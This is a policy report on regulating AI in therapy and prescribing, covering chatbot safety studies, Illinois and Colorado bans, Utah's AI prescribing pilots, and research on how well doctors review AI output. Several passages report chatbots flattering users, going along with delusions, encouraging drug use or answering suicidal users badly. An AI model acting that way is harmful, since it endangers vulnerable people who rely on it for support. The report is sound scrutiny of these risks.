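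Moore and colleagues also asked the models about invented people with mental illnesses, for example whether the model would work closely with such a person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38 per cent of the time, and the largest Llama model 75 per cent. These answers are weaker evidence, because a model that gives stigmatising answers to a survey may still treat a client well.

Moore and colleagues limited their conclusions to systems similar to those of April 2025, and the companies have since replaced the main models in the study. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5, which it has also since replaced, behaved as intended in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. More recent work has also looked at the quality of therapy. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but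 struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes researchers who scored AI sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The AI was very empathetic but often failed to fit its techniques to the person.

These figures don't measure how often people in crisis get bad answers. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the 9 per cent failure rate applied to them, about 100,000 people a week would get poor replies, but the true number could be much lower because OpenAI chose hard conversations for its test.

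A survey cited by Moore and colleagues gives another rough indication. It covered American adults with diagnosed mental health conditions who had used language models. Almost half had used them for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9 per cent reported dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies or similar problems. A survey like this may miss people who were badly harmed.

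SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in which Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. They concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots hallucinate, show bias or flatter users, and how these behaviors affect users.

### What the trials reveal about supervision

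No trial described here compared a supervised chatbot with the same chatbot unsupervised. They do show how differently researchers have used human staff.

| AI tested | Participants | What people did to keep it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical symptoms | Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it |
| Kai | 995 distressed students | A support team was on call day and night for when the software detected risk |
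| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | Both relied on automatic safeguards |
| AI feedback in online therapy | Adults with social anxiety disorder | Psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback |

Therabot's staff contacted users 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The 106 users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff stepped in about once for every 1,000 messages. The rate looks more serious when counted by user, since the safety concerns affected about one user in seven if each involved a different person. The researchers had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, so emergencies would probably be more common among users of an app open to everyone.

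Nobody knows what would have happened to those users without the staff. Some may have been in danger, and others may have needed no help. Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. He thinks a team must be able to intervene, immediately if necessary.

This supports monitoring, but not the kind of supervision that the strictest laws require. Staff in the Therabot trial read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them, like the counsellor who read the night-time chatbot's transcripts the next morning. The best-known trial of AI therapy therefore tested an arrangement that Illinois and Colorado forbid clinics to use.

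Kai's on-call team is a cheaper kind of supervision. According to EurekAlert!, the software alerts the team when it detects acute distress, and a person can then step in. This works only if the software recognises the danger, and it might miss someone who calmly says they are already dead.

The social anxiety trial is the closest to ordinary supervised practice. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* reports that patients improved by similar amounts whether a therapist wrote their feedback or AI wrote it and a psychologist reviewed it. The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction. It suggests that therapists may be able to delegate some writing to AI, but not that treatment can go ahead without them.

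A trial that directly tested whether supervision prevents serious harm would have to be very large. Suppose an unsupervised chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000 and supervision halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Kai trial had fewer than 1,000 people in total. A trial will probably never settle the question, so regulators need reports of emergencies from products already in use.

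### Why supporters want the bans

Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois law, began working on it after social workers told him about apps that gave dangerous advice. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, he recounts a therapist's report that a chatbot had encouraged someone with an addiction to take more drugs. Stories like this can't show how common the problem is, but Moore and colleagues' results make them believable.

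Supporters of the bans also have arguments that don't depend on error rates. A therapist must keep a client's secrets, and courts usually cannot force the therapist to reveal them, but a consumer app may be bound only by its privacy policy and general privacy law. A licensing board can also revoke the licence of a therapist who behaves badly, but it has no such power over an app because apps aren't licensed.

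These are good reasons to regulate the apps, but a state can address each one without a ban. Utah bars chatbot companies from selling or sharing users' health information. England's solicitors' regulator made named solicitors accountable for everything Garfield.Law's software produces, and a state could likewise make named therapists accountable for a chatbot.

Moore and colleagues object more fundamentally that a therapeutic relationship needs a human with an identity and something at stake. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. But users can feel a bond with software that has nothing at stake, so these ratings don't refute the objection. If the feeling is what helps people recover, as the Kai trial tentatively suggests, the objection matters less to treatment than to accountability.

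Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that general chatbots keep users coming back by telling them what they want to hear, which she called "the antithesis of therapy". The association's November 2025 health advisory warned people not to rely on generative chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, and called for rigorous trials, better privacy and special protection for young and vulnerable users.

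### Where might the users go instead?

Wright also criticizes the bans for not addressing people who take their problems to ChatGPT or Character.AI, which their companies describe as something other than therapy. She expects that well-tested chatbots, with humans monitoring the conversations, could eventually help meet the need for care. The association's position is therefore closer to strict regulation than to a permanent ban.

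Jacobson says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Moore and colleagues, who oppose AI therapists, accept that only 48 per cent of Americans who need mental health care receive it. Without a given chatbot, many people would realistically use another one or get no help.

Companies have made the same argument for their own products. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the AI therapy app Ash was turning away people in Illinois with a message that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but the law does work roughly that way. The report shows that the ban made a product unavailable in Illinois, but it doesn't cover what the app's users did next.

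The effect of banning a therapy app depends on what its users do instead. Suppose 10,000 people lose access to an app. Of these, 1,000 find a therapist, 5,000 switch to a general chatbot and 4,000 go without help. Suppose also that serious harm comes to one in 1,000 people who see a therapist, five in 1,000 who use the general chatbot and three in 1,000 who get no help. In total, 38 people are seriously harmed. If the banned app would have harmed two in 1,000, or 20 people, the ban increased the number harmed. If the app was as dangerous as the general chatbot, it would have harmed 50 people, and the ban reduced the number.

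The critics' argument therefore holds only if the specialised app is safer than what people would use instead. That may be true of Therabot, whose staff read every message, but the commercial therapy chatbots in Moore and colleagues' tests did worse than GPT-4o. A state could reasonably ban an app whose maker cannot show that it is safer than ChatGPT.

Researchers would have to compare Illinois and Nevada with similar states, before and after the change in law, to find out what effect the laws have had. They would need to measure therapy appointments, emergency visits for self-harm, and how many people turned to general chatbots. A fall in therapy app downloads would show only that people and companies had obeyed the law.

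### What would justify each kind of rule?

The evidence suggests that people do not come to harm mainly because they mistake software for a licensed therapist, so disclosure alone may not be enough to protect them. In the social anxiety trial, telling patients whether a human or an AI had written their feedback changed what they believed about it but had no detectable effect on their symptoms. A notice that the chatbot is AI also does not protect a user whose delusion the chatbot then encourages. Disclosure may suffice for a journaling app with healthy users, but it is a weak safeguard for someone in crisis.

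The case for a supervision rule is stronger, though incomplete. It would need evidence that human monitors notice emergencies, respond in time and prevent injuries that automatic safeguards miss. The Therabot trial supports the first point, because staff found problems that needed a response. It doesn't show that the monitor must hold a licence or join every conversation. On present evidence, a state could reasonably require a qualified person to be on call and someone to review the conversations, but Colorado's requirement that a therapist join every exchange goes further than the research supports.

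Justifying a complete ban would require evidence that chatbots do more harm than good even with monitoring, and that their users would not move to something worse. A temporary ban on chatbot therapy for people with psychosis or mania is easy to defend, because the Therabot trial excluded them and the tested models often went along with delusions. The evidence for a ban is weak for adults with mild or moderate depression, especially when the ban stops a licensed counsellor from supervising a client's use of a therapy chatbot but lets the client use ChatGPT alone. Illinois could test its rule by letting a few clinics offer a supervised chatbot, provided they report every emergency and every reply that staff correct.

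## What happens when a state lets AI prescribe under supervision?

Utah is already running trials of AI prescribing. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew residents' prescriptions. By October it had also approved Legion Health's AI for renewing psychiatric medicines and Nolla Health's for issuing first prescriptions for acne. Each company works under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state suspends specific rules for a limited, monitored trial.

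### Which rules Utah suspended

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, cannot suspend a rule by itself. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For doctors, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, as long as the company follows the agreement. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records.

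The contract also protects doctors. Every renewal carries a doctor's name, and the division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, and who deals with neither the patient nor another provider. The promise probably doesn't cover a doctor who reads a renewal and approves it carelessly, because that doctor has done more than serve as the named prescriber. The contract therefore seems to leave that doctor open to discipline while protecting one who never reads the renewal. Yet in the second version of the blood-thinner case, the board had an easy case because the doctor never looked. The promise is hard to reconcile with the AI office's claim that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched".

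In return, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Every month it reports how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaint or harm it knows about. The AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which also ends the protection. That makes the permission much easier to withdraw than a doctor's licence.

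### How a renewal works

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for more recent prescriptions. The AI then asks why she takes the medicine and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

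Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. It cannot start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. If the patient in the clinic example took apixaban, the AI would have no authority to tell her to stop, but it could renew her prescription without recognising her bruises as a warning.

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors check only 5 to 10 per cent each month.

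Phase one was due to end after 250 patients. The AI office later decided that each group of medicines needs its own 250 renewals, and the office must still approve the move to the next phase. If the groups are the classes in the medicines list, which has at least nine, doctors will have checked at least 2,250 renewals by the time all the groups have moved on. A rarely used group, such as eye medicines, could stay under full review for a long time.

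Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its agreement with Utah was due to end in October unless the state extended it. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have announced an extension or a move to phase two by early December, so the pilot's status is uncertain.

### What the first five months showed

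TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises early results that Utah published in May. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 cases and referred 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information about the other 65. They thought 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious, but the AI office welcomed that caution in a new system.

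A second doctor reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that agreement rises from 91 to 97 per cent if a renewal counts as appropriate whenever either doctor approved it. This method can only raise the figure, because nobody seems to have rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they worked from the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had failed to ask about. The state has since started an independent review.

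In slides for the medical board, Utah pointed out that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The comparison is fair, but the American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that a system is safe to work independently. Two doctors and an AI can all approve a renewal for a patient whose kidneys are failing if none of them has seen a recent blood test.

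About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. A doctor had to approve every renewal, so these results describe the AI and the doctors working together. Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about, and it may not learn about a patient who falls ill months later and goes to another clinic.

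An outside security test found possible weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit. The AI office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that firm limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. It acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

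### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this judgement patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also accused the state of letting financial motives override its duty to protect patients.

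The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the state's AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They considered the pilot to be "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and suggested that its members should have acted in a public meeting instead of by letter.

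The board's chair, Alan Smith, said in an Associated Press interview that members had effectively been told they had no say. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), which includes the interview, also reports that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board considers itself best placed to judge the standard of care. Its members know more about refills than the AI office does. But in a malpractice suit, a jury would decide whether that standard was met, and it could disagree with both the board and the state.

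The state's reply works fairly well for phase one, if the doctors have enough information and read it carefully. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which patients can receive medicine before any doctor has reviewed the renewal. Those phases are the purpose of the pilot, since a system that needs a doctor for every renewal saves doctors much less time. The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a doctor reviews them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

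The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends the agreement because it defines responsibility in advance. This helps pharmacists and doctors, since a pharmacist who fills an AI-authorised prescription outside such a trial could be breaking professional rules. But the agreement mainly settles whom the state will discipline, and leaves open who must compensate an injured patient.

The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, and new proposals now go to it before approval.

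### Does the AI need the patient's full record?

Critics also objected that Doctronic can see which medicines a patient has collected but not necessarily her test results, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers three responses. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or give her a free telehealth appointment. It could make Doctronic recommend these steps and record why a patient declines. Or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option.

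Utah's AI office gave several reasons. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out some of the people the pilot is supposed to help. Many ordinary refills get little individual attention because a covering doctor is working through a queue of requests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. The office also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

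The office accepted that these comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and a full record is most useful for the long-term illnesses that Doctronic handles.

The office's main reason for not requiring records is less convincing. It argued that the medicines list already excludes the drugs for which a record would matter most. But the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes medicine on the list. It also proposes that patients on blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. If those results are necessary for safety, a patient who refuses to share her record should sometimes have to see a doctor instead.

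The other safeguards proposed for blood thinners would suit the patient in the clinic example. Before each renewal, the AI would ask about unusual bruising and other signs of bleeding, and she would be sent to a doctor if she reported any. The office has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

### What a malpractice policy for AI can do

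Under the Doctronic agreement, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from its work. The agreement does not specify who is responsible for a wrong renewal or what standard of care applies. It also has no clause requiring insurance, although the AI office now describes insurance or self-insurance as a condition of its agreements.

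The agreement could make it harder for a patient to use the lack of a licence as evidence of carelessness, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over medical advice have tried to do. Doctronic would answer that Utah had allowed its AI to authorise renewals. The patient's lawyer would reply that the state had promised only not to enforce the licensing law, and had expressly left patients' remedies unchanged.

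In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* Doctronic's claim that the malpractice policy covering its AI ensures that the system "is held to the same legal standards as a doctor". An ordinary liability policy cannot do that, because it commits the insurer to pay what the insured company legally owes, and a court has to decide first whether the company owes anything. If a judge ruled that Doctronic had no professional duty to the patient, the insurer would have nothing to pay on a malpractice claim. If the judge instead treated the AI as a defective product, the insurer might argue that a malpractice policy doesn't cover the claim. Whether it does would depend on the policy's wording, which does not appear to be public.

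The policy still provides money for compensation that a young company might not have, and it gives the insurer a reason to check how often the AI is wrong. The insurer could even agree with Doctronic to assess claims by the standard that applies to doctors when it offers settlements. But a patient who rejects the offer would have to persuade a court to apply that standard.

In May, the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor-patient relationship, though the company could have used them to promise patients a doctor's duty. The terms also stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce such terms, as California's Supreme Court did in *Tunkl*, but they could have discouraged patients from suing. The office asked Doctronic to remove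 the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals.

The office described Doctronic in the same memo as "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure" for doctors. The memo doesn't bind a court, but a patient's lawyer would quote it.

Michelle Mello is less convinced that the responsibility is clear. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she explained that courts have not settled whether the company shares the signing doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide. She considers most of the medicines low-risk but worries more about "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use soon leads to many others, or a company changes an approved system without the same scrutiny.

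AI prescribing already shows some signs of expanding. Doctronic's founders have talked about adding injectable drugs and, eventually, issuing new prescriptions for antibiotics. Utah approved another company's AI for new prescriptions about nine months after it announced the first AI for renewals.

### Psychiatric medicines and acne

Legion Health's AI renews maintenance medicines for conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it cannot renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled drugs. It must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. As with Doctronic, patients keep their right to sue.

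Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI assesses a patient's acne and issues the first prescription, whereas a renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision. The AI uses facial photographs and structured questions to choose from a fixed set of topical treatments. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

For the pilot's first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample until the agreement ends on 5 October 2027. The AI office describes stricter review in the first stage, with two independent doctors approving each prescription, but less frequent checks later, with weekly reviews in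 the second stage and monthly audits in the third.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Issue first prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Doctor reviews every case beforehand | 250 renewals in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
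| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases, which means an agreement rate of at least 98.4 per cent. Doctronic's initial rate of 91 per cent would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's, and its adjusted rate of 97 per cent would pass only Nolla's. The tasks differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Utah set no required rate in its first agreement, so it could decide later what was good enough.

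Utah has also approved August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had started by early October.

### What Utah cannot waive

A state can suspend only its own laws. Sara Gerke, who helped write the medical boards' statement on AI, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot therefore leaves several questions of federal law open. If the AI is a medical device, it may have needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. She also asked whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe.

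Both companies would find it hard to use the FDA's exclusion for decision support software, because in the later phases patients can receive the medicine before a health professional reviews their case. Nolla's AI also analyses photographs of skin, which the FDA may treat as medical images.

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA decided that the system was an unauthorised device, Utah's agreement would be no defence, because it leaves all federal law in force. The AI office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority.

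Keeping a doctor's name on each prescription may help with Gerke's other question. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and the companies can argue that the named doctor is that practitioner. That argument is weaker if the doctor knew nothing about the patient when the prescription went out.

### Should AI have its own licence?

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants AI systems to meet common standards as demanding as those for doctors, who train and take examinations for years before they can practise. In a *Health Affairs* article reported by TechTarget, he compared such standards with the standardisation of medical training, which protected patients from unproven practitioners. Legislators in states including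 Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

A common standard would improve on Utah's approach, in which the required agreement rate varies by contract. It could also limit each licence to a particular version and task, so a company would need new approval to move from renewals to antibiotics. That would address much of Mello's concern about scope creep.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, argues that doctors must remain responsible for clinical decisions because medicine depends on judgement and accountability as well as correct answers. California's attorney general made a similar argument in 1982 against letting corporations practise medicine. Software has no career to lose, but suspending one AI system's licence would stop it from treating anyone in the state, whereas suspending a doctor stops only that doctor.

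A licence could also give companies more protection than they have now. Utah can end a mitigation agreement without giving a reason, and the company has no property right in it. If courts treated an AI licence as property, as they do a doctor's, the state would normally have to give notice and hold a hearing before revoking it. Legislators could limit this protection by making the licence short-term and easy to suspend.

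A state licence would not replace the FDA's review either. But a licensing statute could make the company owe each patient the same duty of care that a doctor owes, which Doctronic's insurance policy cannot do.

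## Does review by a licensed professional make AI safer?

Legislators and regulators mostly assume that professional review makes AI safer. California does not require an AI notice on a message that a licensed provider has read, the FDA leaves some software unregulated because a doctor can check it, and Illinois lets AI draft a treatment plan if a therapist approves it. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly on doctors, and found that reviewers catch errors but also approve bad advice and sometimes replace good advice with their own mistakes.

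### What a reviewer can still prevent

A professional can take part while the AI talks to the client, as Colorado requires of therapists. Under prior review, a professional approves each output before it takes effect. Under retrospective review, a professional checks every output or only a sample afterwards.

| Kind of review | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time participation | A dangerous reply, before the client acts on it | Anything that takes longer to check than the conversation allows |
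| Prior review of every output | A wrong dose or plan, before the patient sees it | Facts the AI never asked about |
| Retrospective review of every output | Mistakes that take days or weeks to cause harm | Harm within hours |
| Retrospective review of a sample | Faults that recur often | Rare errors, and most individual ones |

The patient on blood thinners had her stroke three weeks after the AI told her to stop taking them. A doctor who read every message the next morning could have phoned her in time, but one who read a tenth of the messages once a month would probably never have seen hers. If she had asked about crushing chest pain instead, even a review the next morning could have been too late.

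### When the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

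The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no hospital would knowingly keep a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The figures therefore don't predict error rates in practice, but they suggest that experience protects only partially.

Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the sound advice helped both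 groups equally, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

Overall harm is much lower when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings and led a pathologist into a mistake in 12 of those. These mistakes occurred in only 0.2 per cent of all readings, but in 10 per cent of the readings in which the AI was wrong.

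*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. That is reassuring, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

People seem to rely on AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, so there is little excuse for the false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A doctor who wants to verify a diagnosis may have to redo it from the beginning, which takes the time the AI was supposed to save.

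### When the reviewer ignores good advice

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, AI checks clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As an officer writes up a visit, a tool called AI Consult reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge the warning but can leave the decision unchanged.

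*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing which group they came from. Officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

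The doctors who rated the visits often disagreed about whether an officer had made an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any rule that judges an AI by how often one reviewer agrees with it has the same problem, because another reviewer might judge the same cases differently.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent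 fall to an 8 per cent rise. The officers' notes and treatment plans did improve. According to epocrates, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit to health in clinics like these.

The officers in the trial were more inclined to disregard good advice from the AI than to accept bad advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 716. Giving a person the final say protects patients from the AI's mistakes, but it also leaves the person's own mistakes uncorrected.

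### When the AI is better than its reviewer

In October 2026 Microsoft published a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

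凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the comparison did not include specialists, who would normally treat patients like those in the hard cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation also did not show what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is planned.

Simulated cases also leave out some difficulties of real practice. A published case has already been solved, and the write-up contains the facts that led to the answer. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and go home before their test results arrive. Most don't have a rare disease, so a system that excels at diagnosing rare diseases could still do harm by looking for them too often.

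Suppose the AI's lead holds up in practice anyway. In 100 cases it gives 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones. A reviewer who corrects a third of the wrong answers gains about six cases, but one who also changes a tenth of the right answers to wrong ones loses about eight. More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a*, review raises accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers corrected) ÷ (share of right answers spoiled) > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

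If an AI is right 83 per cent of the time, review lowers accuracy unless the reviewer is almost five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be 99 times as likely.

Doctors in one experiment fell short of this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the study's counts imply that the AI system, called CORA, was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have done better to accept all its answers. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was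 right. To match CORA's accuracy, they needed to be seven times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, but they were only about three times as likely.

Exam questions suit AI, and dermatologists answering them can't look at the patient's skin as they do at work. On free-text questions about cases published after its training, a version of CORA built on a similar model scored only 62 per cent. Still, *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, that show a similar pattern. Two found that AI improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three.

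Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight, so it can understate the value of review. A doctor who stops the message about the blood thinner is worth having even if they also needlessly change several harmless ones. That is a good reason to review outputs that could do serious damage, but a weaker reason to review everything.

Review can also cause harm by delaying treatment. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle describes patients who ran out of medicine and waited days for a refill. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians replies that human involvement is still necessary for appropriate care. Going several days without a familiar medicine may be more dangerous for a stable patient than an unreviewed renewal, but someone first has to establish that the patient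 is stable.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients and prepares cases for a doctor to review. The test used 60 simulated scenarios in which actors played patients by text. g-AMIE asked about symptoms but could not give individual advice, and a second AI agent checked its messages for such advice. It then drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor could read the whole conversation, edit the draft, and either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Two groups of clinicians did the same job as g-AMIE under the same restrictions. Independent doctors rated the final decisions higher when g-AMIE had prepared the case than when the clinicians had. Supervising g-AMIE also took less time than full consultations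 had taken doctors in earlier research.

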